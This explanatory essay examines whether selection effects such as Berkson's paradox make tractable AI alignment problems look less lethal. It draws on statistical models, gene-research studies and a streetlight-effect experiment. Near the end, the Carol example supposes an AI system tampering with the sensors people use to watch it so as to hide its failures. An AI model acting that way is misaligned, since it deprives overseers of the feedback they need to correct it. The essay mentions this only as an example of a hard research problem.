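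Their inequality can also be reversed. Smoke usually comes from a fire, which needs both fuel and a spark, but it can have other sources. Someone who sees smoke and then learns that there was fuel nearby should think a spark more likely, because the fuel makes a fire a more likely source of the smoke. Similarly, if a funder mostly backed problems that are both lethal and quick to test, the fast problems among those studied would look more lethal than the slow ones. This requires that having both traits raise a problem's chance of being studied by more than the product of their separate effects. In the table each trait alone doubles the chance, so the factor exceeds 1 only if problems with both have a chance above 40%.

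The most natural way to think about a funding decision may be that each trait adds points to a problem's chance of being selected. For example, fast feedback might add 40 percentage points and lethality 30. Jiang and Ding show that whenever two traits both raise the chance of selection and their effects add up, the odds ratio between them is lower among the selected than in the population. The same is true if each trait multiplies the odds of selection, as in the logistic models that statisticians use by default. If a problem with neither trait has a 10% chance and each trait multiplies the odds by 4, selection multiplies the odds ratio by 0.68. If the basic chance is only 0.1%, that factor is close to 1, because odds and chances are nearly equal when both are tiny.

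This lets us reason backwards from a selected sample to the whole population. In a study of sudden infant death that Jiang and Ding reanalyse, the odds ratio between a mother's use of antibiotics in pregnancy and the death of her child was 1.42. If antibiotic use and a death each made a family more likely to enter the study, and having both gave no extra boost, the ratio in the whole population must be at least as high, apart from sampling error. Likewise, if the tractable problems on the research agenda were still the more lethal ones under a points system, the correlation between tractability and lethality among all problems would have to be at least as positive.

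The last row of the table matters for the critics' case because Yudkowsky suspects that researchers avoid unpleasant problems at which they will probably fail. Suppose that this leads them to avoid lethal problems. Fast feedback still adds 40 percentage points to a problem's chance of being studied, but lethality now subtracts 30. Of the 1,000 problems, researchers then study 435 with fast feedback, of which 30 are lethal (6.9%), and 235 with slow feedback, of which 10 are lethal (4.3%). Claim A is false, because the tractable problems on the agenda are the more lethal ones, which is the opposite of the slogan's correlation. Claim B is true, and the critics' complaint would be justified, because 6% of studied problems are lethal compared with 18% of unstudied ones.

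### The problems nobody chose

A selection rule that leaves the odds ratio unchanged among studied problems can still change it among unstudied ones. If the chances of being studied are 5%, 40%, 10% and 80%, the odds ratio among studied problems stays at 1. The chances of *not* being studied are then 95%, 60%, 90% and 20%, and the same formula gives an odds ratio among unstudied problems of (0.2 × 0.95) / (0.6 × 0.9), or about 0.35.

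If 10% of both fast and slow problems are lethal, then under this rule 18% of the studied problems are lethal at either speed. Among the unstudied problems, about 3.6% of the fast ones and 9.5% of the slow ones are lethal, because researchers have already taken most of the problems that were both fast and lethal. Someone who listed the neglected problems could notice that the easy ones were mostly harmless and conclude that danger and difficulty go together by nature.

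A noisy-OR does the reverse. A problem stays unstudied only if every possible attraction fails, and because the attractions act independently, the chance of that is the product of their separate chances of failing. In the table's example, the chances of staying unstudied are 90%, 36%, 45% and 18%. Since (0.18 × 0.9) / (0.36 × 0.45) = 1, the unstudied problems show no correlation, while the studied ones show a strong negative correlation. *"Conditional Inter-Causally Independent" node distributions* (Agosta, 2013) describes how, in a noisy-OR, the dependence between two causes can vanish for one state of the evidence and not for the other.

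Nguyen and colleagues point out that no rule that uses both traits can leave both the studied and unstudied sets undistorted. For the studied set to be undistorted, p(both) × p(neither) must equal p(fast only) × p(lethal only). For the unstudied set, the same must hold after subtracting each chance from 1. Expanding the second condition and substituting the first gives p(both) + p(neither) = p(fast only) + p(lethal only). Two pairs of numbers with the same product and the same sum are the same pair, so there are two possibilities. If p(neither) = p(fast only) and p(both) = p(lethal only), feedback has no effect on selection. If p(neither) = p(lethal only) and p(both) = p(fast only), lethality has no effect.

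Nguyen and colleagues also show that if both traits raise the chance of selection, the distortion is negative in at least one of the two sets. Choosing problems by feedback alone avoids this distortion because it doesn't use lethality.

### What selection on feedback does change

Researchers who choose by feedback alone still end up with an unrepresentative set of problems. If fast problems were already less lethal, the studied problems will also be less lethal on average. Suppose researchers again study 80% of the fast problems and 10% of the slow ones, in the population where 4% of the 500 fast problems and 16% of the 500 slow ones are lethal. Of the 450 problems they study, 24 are lethal (5.3%), compared with 76 of the 550 they don't study (13.8%).

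Claims A and B are then both true, and the critics would have good reason to worry about what the field leaves out. Selection produced the difference between studied and unstudied problems, but only because the two traits were already linked. When the traits are independent in the population, selection doesn't change the averages.

Choosing problems for fast feedback also narrows the range of feedback, which usually makes an existing correlation look weaker. The same thing happens with entrance examinations. *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* (Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues, 2016) mentions that Austrian medical schools select applicants by an examination alone. Nobody can observe how the rejected applicants would have done. Among the admitted students, who all scored well, examination marks predict later success less well than they would among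 all applicants.

Pfaffel and colleagues give a standard correction, due to Thorndike, for recovering the full correlation from the weakened one. Solved in the other direction, it predicts how much the correlation will weaken:

r = uρ / √(1 − ρ² + u²ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation in the population, r is the correlation among the selected problems, and u is the standard deviation of feedback among the selected problems divided by its standard deviation in the population. The formula assumes a straight-line relationship with even scatter around it. Suppose that feedback and lethality have a correlation of −0.5, that feedback scores follow a bell curve, and that researchers study the fifth of problems with the fastest feedback. Then u is about 0.47 and r is about −0.26.

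Among the studied problems, a given difference in feedback speed still goes with the same difference in average lethality. But these problems vary less in feedback speed, so other factors account for a larger share of the differences in their lethality.

Choosing problems for fast feedback can also strengthen the correlation. If only 100 of 1,000 problems gave fast feedback, and researchers studied 90% of those and 10% of the other 900, they would study 90 of each kind. Feedback speed would then vary more among the studied problems than in the population. With the same lethal shares of 4% and 16%, and so the same odds ratio, the correlation would strengthen from −0.10 to −0.20. A stronger correlation among studied problems therefore doesn't prove that lethality influenced the choice.

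In the more usual case, the narrowed range could mislead the field's defenders. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* describes the mistake of judging an entrance examination by how well it ranks the people who passed it, which the psychologist Cyril Burt called a "time-honoured fallacy". Someone who found only a weak relation between feedback and lethality among studied problems would make the same mistake by concluding that the relation must be weak in general.

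## How strong is the correlation when importance also counts?

If researchers care about lethality as well as feedback, a cut-off rule can produce a strong negative correlation between the two among the problems they study. The strength of the correlation depends on how few problems they study, how much weight they give each trait, and how well they can tell which problems are lethal. It is easier to calculate when the traits are scored than when they are recorded as yes or no.

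### A cut-off on the sum of two scores

Suppose every problem in the population has a tractability score T and a lethality score L. The two scores are independent, and each follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Researchers study a problem if T + L passes a cut-off, so both traits count equally.

The sum T + L and the difference T − L are independent in the population, and each has a variance of 2. Selection depends only on the sum, so the difference keeps its variance of 2 among the studied problems. The sum cannot fall below the cut-off among these problems, which reduces its variance to 2(1 − d), where d is the fraction of the variance that selection removes.

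T is half the sum plus half the difference, and L is half the sum minus half the difference. Among studied problems this gives:

variance of T = variance of L = [2(1 − d) + 2] / 4 = 1 − d/2

covariance of T and L = [2(1 − d) − 2] / 4 = −d/2

correlation = −(d/2) / (1 − d/2) = −d / (2 − d)

The fraction d depends only on the share of problems that researchers study. Elwert and Segarra (2020), in *Instrumental Variables with Treatment-Induced Selection*, give the formula, which comes from a 1965 result by Tallis:

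d = λ(λ − s)

Here s is the cut-off and λ is the average sum among studied problems, both measured in standard deviations of the sum. For the top tenth, s is 1.282 and λ is 1.755, so d = 1.755 × 0.473 = 0.83 and the correlation is −0.83/1.17 = −0.71.

| Share studied | d | Correlation among studied problems | Their average lethality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 71% | 0.50 | −0.33 | 0.34 |
| Top half | 0.64 | −0.47 | 0.56 |
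| Top fifth | 0.78 | −0.64 | 0.99 |
| Top tenth | 0.83 | −0.71 | 1.24 |
| Top hundredth | 0.90 | −0.82 | 1.88 |

Leaving out only the bottom 29% of problems already gives a correlation of −0.33. A stricter cut-off makes the correlation more negative because the studied problems lie closer to the line where T + L equals the cut-off, and along that line T falls as L rises.

As in McElreath's grant simulation, the selected group still scores well on both traits. A stricter cut-off strengthens the tendency in claim A (among studied problems, the tractable ones are less lethal). It also raises the average lethality of the studied problems, which makes claim B (studied problems are less lethal than unstudied ones) more clearly false.

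The exact figures depend on the assumption that both scores follow bell curves, though the negative sign is less sensitive to it. If both scores instead follow an exponential distribution, in which most problems score low and a few score very high, the correlation in the top tenth is −0.74. If both are spread evenly between 0 and 10, the correlation is −0.50, whether researchers study the top half or the top hundredth.

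### Unequal weights

Researchers may care much more about feedback than about lethality. If tractability has a weight of 1 and lethality a weight of w, the same reasoning gives:

correlation = −wd / √[(1 + w² − d)(1 + w² − w²d)]

| Weight on lethality | Top half | Top tenth | Top hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.10 | −0.20 | −0.28 |
| 0.3 | −0.28 | −0.49 | −0.62 |
| 0.5 | −0.39 | −0.63 | −0.76 |
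| 1 | −0.47 | −0.71 | −0.82 |

If researchers choose problems by tractability alone, their selection creates no correlation between tractability and lethality. But giving lethality even a small weight has a large effect. When lethality counts a tenth as much as tractability, the correlation in the top tenth is −0.20. At three tenths it is −0.49, about two-thirds of the figure for equal weights.

This happens because selection leaves little variation in tractability. When lethality has a weight of 0.1, the standard deviation of tractability falls from 1 among all problems to 0.42 among the studied ones. Many of the studied problems lie close to the cut-off, where a little extra lethality can decide whether researchers take them up. The average lethality score of the studied problems is only 0.17, though, so they would be barely more dangerous than problems chosen at random. A field could therefore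 show a visible trade-off between tractability and lethality even if its researchers paid very little attention to lethality.

If w is negative, meaning lethality deters researchers, the correlation is again positive. When w is −0.3, the top tenth has a correlation of +0.49 and an average lethality score of −0.50.

### How much selection can hide

Tractability and lethality might be positively correlated in the population. This could happen if, for example, dangerous failures tended to be conspicuous ones. With a population correlation of ρ and equal weights, the sum starts with a variance of 2(1 + ρ) and the difference with 2(1 − ρ). Selection again shrinks only the first, so the correlation among studied problems is:

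[2ρ − d(1 + ρ)] / [2 − d(1 + ρ)]

The correlation after selection is zero when ρ = d/(2 − d), which is the size of the correlation that selection creates between independent traits. Selecting the top tenth makes any positive population correlation below about 0.71 negative.

A script that McElreath posted online under the name rmcelreath (2017) illustrates this with journal papers. It gives 500 papers scores for rigour and innovation that have a correlation of +0.25, then accepts the 10% with the highest total scores. The formula gives a correlation of −0.56 among accepted papers, although any single run will differ somewhat because it accepts only 50. Even accepting half of the papers would change the correlation from +0.25 to about −0.25.

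The formula can also be used to estimate the correlation among all problems from the correlation among the selected ones. Suppose a critic rated the problems on the research agenda and found a correlation of −0.5 between tractability and lethality. If researchers had picked the top tenth by an equally weighted sum, the correlation among all problems would be about +0.33. The critic's finding would then be evidence that tractable problems are generally more lethal. Only a correlation below −0.71 on the agenda would point to a negative correlation among all problems, and −0.8 would imply about −0.21. These conclusions depend on the assumed selection rule, which nobody has measured for alignment research.

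### Misjudged lethality

So far, researchers have known how lethal each problem is. In practice they can only go by how lethal it seems. Let perceived lethality have a correlation of q with the real thing, and let researchers study the top tenth by the sum of tractability and perceived lethality. Tractability and *perceived* lethality still have a correlation of −0.71 among the studied problems. For real lethality, the correlation is weaker:

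correlation = −qd / √[(2 − d)(2 − q²d)]

| Correlation of perceived with real lethality | Correlation of tractability with real lethality | Average real lethality score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.71 | 1.24 |
| 0.8 | −0.51 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | −0.29 | 0.62 |
| 0.2 | −0.11 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

At q = 0.5, the correlation weakens from −0.71 to −0.29 if researchers' ratings are no more spread out than the true scores. If errors of judgement add to the spread and researchers take the ratings at face value, the correlation is weaker still, at −0.20, because the ratings dominate the choice. If researchers sensibly discount the unreliable ratings, the correlation returns to −0.29.

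Critics therefore have to choose between arguing that the field can't recognize the lethal problems and arguing from Berkson's paradox. If those problems are illegible, in Wei Dai's sense, to researchers as well as to company leaders, then actual lethality has little influence on what researchers study, and selection can't create much of a correlation between tractability and lethality.

Blindness would support the critics in a different way, by lowering the average lethality of the problems studied. Lu and Smits (2026), in *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection*, prove a general version of this result. When an evaluator fills a fixed share of places, scaling up the errors of assessment can't raise the average true value of what is selected, and usually lowers it. The proof doesn't assume bell curves or errors that are unrelated to true value. They also note that two groups choosing from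 identical pools can differ in the average value of what they select because one judges less accurately. A research community that studies less lethal problems than its rival may therefore have worse information rather than different priorities.

The result can change if the evaluator applies a fixed standard and accepts everything that meets it. More error can then raise the average value of the accepted cases, partly because some cases just above the standard drop out. Lu and Smits find that, with independent, normally distributed errors, this happens only when the standard is low enough that about 80% of cases would pass if judged without error. Alignment research seems unlikely to have the staff to accept that large a share of problems.

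Errors could also be systematic. If the most lethal problems tended to look the least alarming, with q at −0.5, the more tractable studied problems would tend to be more lethal (a correlation of +0.29), and studied problems would on average be less lethal than problems in the whole population. Claim B would then hold and claim A would fail, as happens when lethality puts researchers off.

### Multiplying the scores

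A funder might multiply tractability by lethality instead of adding them, reasoning that progress on a harmless problem is worth nothing, and so is work on a dangerous problem if nobody can make progress on it. Multiplying can have two different effects, depending on how the funder uses the result.

Suppose tractability and lethality are each scored 1 or 2, with 100 problems in each of the four combinations. One funder supports every problem whose scores have a product of at least 2, which excludes only those that score 1 on both traits. Among the supported problems, all of those with a tractability of 1 have a lethality of 2, compared with half of those with a tractability of 2. The two traits are therefore negatively correlated in this group, as they are when a funder selects by the sum of the scores.

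Requiring T × L to exceed a threshold is the same as requiring log T + log L to exceed the logarithm of that threshold. So if the logarithms of the two scores follow independent bell curves, all the figures above apply to the logarithms.

Another funder holds a lottery in which a problem's chance of support is 20% times the product of its tractability (T) and lethality (L). On average, it supports 20 problems that score 1 on both traits, 40 of each mixed kind and 80 that score 2 on both. Two-thirds of the supported problems have a lethality of 2 at either level of tractability (40 of 60, and 80 of 120), so there is no correlation. The logarithm of the chance is a constant plus log T plus log L, with no interaction between the traits. This is the condition that Gkatzionis and colleagues give for selection to leave an association unchanged.

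The lottery keeps tractability and lethality uncorrelated only if no problem's chance has to be capped at 100%. If the funder doubles the budget and sets the chance at 40% times the product, problems that are high on both traits would need a 160% chance but get 100%. Those high on one trait get 80%, and those high on neither get 40%. As with a cut-off, high lethality is then more common among supported problems with low tractability (67%) than among those with high tractability (56%).

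### Who drew up the list?

Researchers usually choose from problems that somebody has already noticed, described and thought worth listing, rather than from all the problems that might matter. If problems got onto the list by seeming important or tractable, importance and tractability may already be negatively correlated within it, an effect that a narrow definition of an alignment problem can also have.

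Suppose again that there are 1,000 problems, of which half have fast feedback and a tenth are lethal, and that the two traits are independent. The list includes 80% of the problems that are fast, lethal or both, and 20% of the rest. Researchers then choose from the list by feedback alone, studying 80% of the fast problems and 10% of the slow ones.

| Group | All problems | On the list | Studied |
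|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, lethal | 50 | 40 | 32 |
| Fast, mild | 450 | 360 | 288 |
| Slow, lethal | 50 | 40 | 4 |
| Slow, mild | 450 | 90 | 9 |
| Lethal share of fast problems | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Lethal share of slow problems | 10% | 31% | 31% |

The odds-ratio formula that Jiang and Ding use applies to each filter in turn. The list multiplies the odds ratio by (0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.8) = 0.25, and the researchers' choice multiplies it by 1, so the studied problems have an odds ratio of 0.25. The researchers never considered lethality, so asking them how they pick their projects would not reveal where the correlation came from.

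The list also affects how claim B looks. Of the 333 studied problems, 36 are lethal (11%). Of the 197 problems on the list that nobody studies, 44 are lethal (22%), so a critic who compares only these two groups will conclude that the field avoids lethal problems. But only 20 of the 470 unlisted problems are lethal (4%), which brings the share among all 667 unstudied problems to just under 10%. The critic would be right that researchers are passing over 44 lethal problems on the list, but unstudied problems in general are no more likely to be lethal than studied ones.

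A filter on the list matters less if researchers then study only the fastest problems. In the bell-curve model, if the list contains the half of all problems with the highest T + L, the correlation within it is −0.47. Among the most tractable 20% of the list, the correlation is only about −0.06, because nearly all problems with such fast feedback would have made the list however mild they were. The filter's effect is visible when slow problems are included, since those needed high lethality to make the list, and in the table researchers still study a few of them.

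Medical research has similar layers of selection. Munafò and colleagues describe how a study can become less representative when people volunteer, when some drop out, and when scientists pick a subgroup to examine more closely. Scientists have some data on people who drop out but none on people who never volunteered, just as nobody has ratings for problems that never made a list.

### The usual size of the bias

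Correlations of −0.5 or −0.7 are much larger than most that epidemiologists attribute to selection. Banack, Mayeda and colleagues (2024), in *Collider stratification bias II*, conclude that the bias is small in many situations but can reverse the apparent direction of an effect. It tends to be largest when both traits directly affect selection. If selection instead depends on a separate cause of each trait, the bias is typically under 5%, rising to 10–25% when the causes interact or are very common.

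They also calculate upper limits on the bias for a common case in which an exposure affects selection directly, while a hidden factor affects both selection and the outcome. If the hidden factor quadruples the chance of selection and the risk of the outcome, the risk ratio in the selected group can be at most 5.2 times the true one. If it only doubles them, their formula gives a limit of about 1.8. The actual bias may be far smaller.

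A study of prostate cancer shows how small the correlation produced by selection can be. In Swedish data on about 370,000 men, heavier men were less likely to be diagnosed with localised prostate cancer but, once diagnosed, more likely to die of it. Selection might explain this if heavier men needed some other risk factor, such as bad genes, to develop the disease. Stocks, Häggström and Fritz (2025) simulated this possibility in *Collider Bias Is an Insufficient Explanation for the Inverse Obesity Paradox*. In the scenarios they considered plausible, the correlation between weight and the hidden factor among patients stayed below 0.04, and the distortion of the odds ratio for death was generally under 4%.

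This was mainly because weight had little effect on diagnosis. Even when they made each standard deviation of weight or the hidden factor cut the odds of diagnosis to about a third, the correlation among patients was only −0.12. Strong interactions between the two produced correlations from −0.57 to +0.40.

Even a tiny bias can look convincing in a large sample. Munafò and colleagues simulated a population of 9 million people, about 500,000 of whom took part in a study. In the population, a genetic score was unrelated to an outcome, but the outcome affected participation, and so did a trait related to the score. In the most extreme setting, the outcome appeared to fall by 0.008 standard deviations for each standard deviation increase in the score. This is negligible for most purposes, but the 95% confidence interval excluded the true value of zero in all 100 simulated studies.

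Real volunteers can produce larger distortions. The UK Biobank, a medical database, invited 9.2 million people aged 40 to 69, and only 5.5% joined. *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering* (van Alten, Domingue and colleagues, 2024) compared 21 associations in the database with the same associations in census data for the people eligible to join, and all 21 differed. In the census, people in poor health were about 50 percentage points less likely to have paid work, compared with 30 points in the Biobank. People born before 1950 were about 5 points more likely than younger people to report poor health in the census, but about half a point less likely in the Biobank.

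These 21 associations are not a typical sample, because they involve characteristics such as age, education and health that strongly affect who volunteers. When van Alten and colleagues reweighted the database to resemble the census, most links between lifestyle and death changed little. Physical inactivity was one exception. Inactive people died at 1.34 times the rate of very active people before the reweighting, and at 2.03 times the rate afterwards.

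Much of the gap between these findings and the bell-curve figures comes down to how many other things affect selection. In the bell-curve model, nothing but tractability and lethality matters. Real choices also depend on a researcher's skills, a supervisor's interests and luck. Suppose these other influences add up to an independent bell curve, and that tractability and lethality contribute equally to the remaining fraction f of the score's variance. The correlation among studied problems is then:

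−fd / (2 − fd)

For the top tenth, this gives a correlation of −0.71 if the two traits account for all of the variance in the score, −0.26 if they account for half, and −0.04 if they account for a tenth. A correlation of −0.3 would require them to account for about 56%. The logistic rule that Stocks and colleagues used produces even weaker correlations when selection is rare.

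## How do researchers choose problems in practice?

Whether selection makes tractable problems look less lethal depends on how researchers choose problems, and nobody has measured that for alignment. One obstacle is that there is no complete list of the problems the field could work on. Biologists do have such a list for one kind of research subject, the approximately 20,000 human genes that contain instructions for making proteins. Databases record how many papers have appeared on each gene, so researchers can compare the genes that scientists study with the ones they ignore.

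### Why a few genes get most of the papers

In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (2018), Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues tried to predict the number of papers on a gene from its physical, chemical and biological properties. They collected 430 features for each gene, such as its length, the electric charge of its protein and the amount of that protein in certain cells. They then fitted a statistical model to some of the 12,948 genes with complete data and tested it on the others.

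The rank correlation between the predicted and actual numbers of papers was 0.64, where 1 would mean that the model put the genes in exactly the right order. Using only 15 of the features was almost as accurate (0.61). Biologists had already suspected that all 15 affect how easy a gene is to study with traditional methods. For example, a protein is easier to detect if cells make a lot of it.

Researchers also tend to study genes that have been studied before. The 16% of genes that had appeared in a paper by 1991 accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015. Adding the number of papers on each gene's counterparts in other species, such as mice and fruit flies, to the model raised the correlation to 0.87.

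The most-studied genes are more important on average. They are about three to five times as likely to be genes whose loss people tolerate poorly, or to have been linked to diseases or other traits in genome-wide studies. But they receive 13 times as much attention as the least-studied genes, and Stoeger and colleagues conclude that research attention is out of proportion to the genes' importance. Sorting genes by attention guarantees a large gap in attention between the top and the bottom, which weakens this comparison as evidence.

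Their analysis of funding is more direct. They used different kinds of information to predict how much the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) spent on each gene.

| Information given to the model | Rank correlation with NIH spending |
|---|---|
| Gene features, and when papers on counterpart genes first appeared | 0.70 |
| Known links between genes and diseases | 0.43 |
| Both | 0.73 |

A gene's links to disease add little to the model once it includes the other information. However, some of the gene features measure how badly people or cells tolerate mutations, which the team also uses as a sign of importance, so part of the 0.70 may reflect importance. By contrast, the 0.43 may overstate how far importance guides funding, because known links to disease come from past research, and a gene that received more money will tend to have more of them.

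McManus and colleagues objected that several large programmes were already producing tools and data for neglected genes. In their *Reply to “Far away from the lamppost”* (2018), Stoeger and colleagues welcomed these programmes but doubted that they were enough. One recent funding call offered up to seven projects at most $100,000 each, for up to a year, to work on genes for which scientists might have to build the tools from scratch. NIH programmes meant to encourage innovation or exploration still devoted half their resources to the 5% of genes that were already the most studied.

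The reply also mentions a list of 500 genes that get less attention than past patterns would predict, even though they are particularly easy to experiment on. Tractability is evidently not enough to attract researchers. Part of the reason may be that junior scientists can damage their careers by taking up unusual subjects, a suspicion that Stoeger and colleagues say their data confirmed.

### Where neglected genes drop out

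Some genes still get less attention than others, even though many modern experiments test thousands of genes at once. Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, examined 909 such studies to find out why. Neglected genes might rarely produce significant results, researchers might leave those results out of their titles and abstracts, or later scientists might not follow them up.

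Little-known genes are lost mostly when researchers write up their results. In 148 studies of gene activity, 18,295 genes gave a significant result at least once, but only 161 of them were named in the titles and abstracts. Those 161 were much better known than the rest. Later papers that cited these studies named 692 of the genes, which were about as well known as the 161.

The 18,295 genes make up nearly all human genes, so a significant result in one of the 148 studies is weak evidence that a gene is important. An abstract also has room to name only a few genes, so it is more useful to look at which ones the authors picked. Of 45 factors that other scientists had proposed as explanations, 33 were associated with the choice. In the studies of gene activity, authors were about four times as likely to highlight a gene if chemists already had a compound that affected it. Another strong predictor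 was whether laboratories could order ready-made DNA for working with the gene. Richardson and colleagues caution that such tools may exist because many groups already study the gene.

Fear of being ignored wouldn't justify researchers' preference for popular genes. Since 2001, papers on less-studied genes have typically been cited more than papers on popular ones, although for these large experiments the choice of gene made no clear difference to citations.

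Tractability and importance are hard to separate in gene research. In *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility* (June 2026), Eswaran, Zimmermann and colleagues compared the 500 most-studied genes with a random sample from the less-studied half. The typical well-studied gene was about four times as active across the body's tissues. Its protein had also changed less during evolution, with a median score of 0.077 against 0.131 on a standard measure of change. A low score suggests that natural selection removed most changes to the protein because they were harmful, which is a sign that the gene is important. But a gene that has changed little is also more likely to have a close counterpart in mice, which makes it easier to study.

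Tractability and importance therefore seem to be positively correlated among genes, at least in this sense of importance. Biologists who chose genes purely for convenience would still end up with more important ones than average. There is better evidence that importance itself attracts researchers, but it comes from only six genes, which Stoeger and colleagues found were gaining papers quickly after scientists recognised their medical importance.

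The gene studies suggest that researchers give heavy weight to tractability and past attention, and some weight to importance. Because past attention matters so much, any correlation that selection creates between importance and tractability is probably weak. Its sign would depend on whether importance can make up for low tractability, which a model that predicts the number of papers doesn't show.

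### When a decent option is already known

Past results can narrow a search even if everyone chooses rationally. Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024, revised June 2025) explain how with a simple model in *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*. A group of people choose among projects of low, medium or high value. They know how common each value is, but learn a particular project's value only after someone has tried it.

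The game has two rounds. People choose in turn, everyone sees the results, and then they all choose again. If several people pick the same project, each receives its full value, much as several laboratories can build on one published discovery.

Suppose there are five researchers and five projects, and each project has a 60% chance of being worth 0, a 20% chance of being worth 5 and a 20% chance of being worth 10. If nobody knows anything about the individual projects, each researcher tries a different one in the first round and earns 3 on average. There is a 67% chance that at least one project is worth 10, in which case all five researchers work on it in the second round. Over both rounds they earn an average of 11.0 each.

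Now suppose everyone knows from the start that one of the projects is worth 5. A researcher who tries an unknown project instead gives up 2 on average in the first round. The researcher has a 20% chance of finding a project worth 10 and earning 5 more in the second round, an average gain of only 1. All five researchers therefore choose the known project in both rounds. They earn 10 each, and nobody discovers whether a better project exists.

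If four of them had tried the other four projects, the group would have averaged 11.4. The information would have benefited all five, but each explorer would have borne the full loss from their own exploring.

Hoelzemann and colleagues tested the model in an online experiment in December 2024, in which groups of players chose among five options. Revealing a middling option at the start cut the groups' earnings by 5% and their chance of finding the best outcome by 56%, compared with revealing nothing. Revealing a poor option made no significant difference, and revealing a very good one helped. Earnings fell little because the middling option still paid reasonably well. Someone who judged a research field by its average output could miss the much larger loss of breakthroughs.

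The team then looked for the same pattern in research on 3,864 diseases, using a database that scores the evidence linking each disease to particular genes. If scientists had found a moderately promising gene for a disease before 2000, a major breakthrough after that date was 16 percentage points less likely than if all the early candidates had looked poor. Finding a moderately promising gene delayed a breakthrough by 2.8 years on average, compared with a typical wait of about 20 years. Scientists also explored far fewer new genes for a disease after such a find.

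Diseases with a middling early discovery might differ from the others in ways that also make breakthroughs harder. To address this, the team relied on scientists' tendency to first study genes that humans share with mice, because experiments on them are cheaper. Whether these genes are good candidates for a given disease is partly luck. An analysis based on this luck confirmed the result, although it assumes that the overlap with mice affects later breakthroughs only through the early findings. A breakthrough here means a strong link between a gene and a disease, which is still a long way from a cure.

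The experiment partly supports the streetlight criticism, since a group can miss its best options because it already knows of a decent one. But the players explored too little because others would share whatever they found, not because they were avoiding hard or important projects. They knew how much the best project would pay. The effect was weaker when latecomers received less of the reward, and in disease areas with more competition.

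### Rules that people state

Members of the effective altruism movement, who try to find the most effective ways of doing good, use an explicit rule to compare problems. They consider a problem's importance (how much good solving it would do), its tractability (how much of it extra effort would solve) and its neglectedness (how few resources it already receives).

Suppose a problem receives $10 million a year, solving it would save 10,000 lives, and doubling its funding would solve a tenth of it. Another $10 million would then save about 1,000 lives, at a cost of $10,000 each. If the problem already received $100 million a year, doubling its funding would save the same number of lives at a cost of $100,000 each.

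The three factors multiply, so people often score them on a logarithmic scale and add the scores. The careers charity 80,000 Hours gives two extra points for every tenfold increase. A problem that is 100 times as important as another gets four more points for importance, but four fewer for tractability if it is also 100 times less tractable. A funder who supports the problems with the highest totals is applying a cut-off to a sum. If the three scores were independent, equally variable and followed bell curves, the correlation between importance and tractability in the top tenth would be about −0.38, compared with −0.71 without neglectedness.

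Favoring neglected problems also counteracts the pattern in genetics, where well-studied genes attract more study. Someone who scored genes by neglectedness would give lower scores to the few that already account for much of the literature.

Logarithmic scores can mislead people who are unsure how tractable a problem is. A project with a 10% chance of producing 1,000 units of good and a 90% chance of producing one unit produces about 101 units on average, which corresponds to a score of 4.0. But someone who averages the scores of the two outcomes, 6 and 0, gets 0.6, which corresponds to about two units. This mistake undervalues the project by a factor of about 50. It undervalues long shots the most, including dangerous problems on which a breakthrough is unlikely but would have enormous effects.

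Other advice includes tractability in the definition of importance. *Beware the Important Problem (aka, Scope Creep in Research)* (2021) is a blog post by someone who had spent a lot of time on mathematical problems that proved too hard. It quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming, who wanted to call a problem important only if it has "a plausible line of attack". The post recommends keeping many problems in mind and taking one up when a promising approach appears.

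Under Hamming's definition, a problem that could kill everyone is not important until somebody has an idea for solving it. A survey that asked scientists to rate their problems might find that tractable ones were more important simply because the scientists used the word this way. A problem's lethality doesn't depend on whether anyone has an idea for solving it, so Hamming's definition of importance can't be used to measure lethality. As a rule for choosing problems, though, his advice sets separate minimums for seriousness and tractability, which need not create a correlation between them.

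Alignment researchers may consider importance and tractability at different stages. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano observes that people in other fields often choose problems because they are tractable or only just out of reach, such as benchmarks on which they can make progress or theoretical questions that existing techniques seem able to answer. He writes that alignment was chosen for its importance, so nobody has ensured that the problem is soluble. That explains why people entered the field, but they still have to choose problems within it. If they consider only importance when choosing the field and only tractability when choosing problems within it, selection creates no correlation between the two.

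### Alice, Bob and visible progress

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth begins his account of that later choice with two new researchers. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. Bob spends the same time on debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides in front of a judge. Alice learns why her problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and moves to technical governance. Bob has small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep supporting him.

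Wentworth thinks Bob has made no progress on anything likely to be a bottleneck. But the effect of Bob's work on humanity's survival is very hard to measure, while anyone can see that he has produced something.

Even a moderate difference in retention can soon change a field. Suppose 50 people start on problems like Alice's and 50 on problems like Bob's, and that each year half of the first group and 90% of the second continue. After three years, about 6 people remain in the first group and 36 in the second, so 85% of the remaining researchers work on the easier problems, even if nobody preferred easy work at the start.

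This is selection on tractability alone, because impact doesn't affect who stays. It therefore can't make the tractable problems on the agenda less lethal than tractable problems in the population. Wentworth concedes that it also can't show that Bob is working on the wrong thing.

He adds another character, Carol, to explain why individuals move towards easier work before any funder has judged them. Carol notices that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to watch it, which would hide its failures and deprive researchers of feedback. She briefly considers whether anyone could solve the problem without relying on the sensors, sees no way to begin and returns to something easier. She then justifies the switch, perhaps by saying that her work will help with near-term systems that can then solve the hard part. This is still selection on tractability, because she leaves the problem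 when she can't find a starting point.

Wentworth's story about company leaders is different. A chief executive who wants to win the race to build powerful AI meets two safety thinkers, one who believes that alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing, and one whose views leave some room for racing. The executive adopts a version of the more convenient view as the company's official safety strategy. If companies choose research in the same way, a problem's apparent lethality counts against it, and among the problems they study, the tractable ones would tend to look *more* lethal than the less tractable ones.

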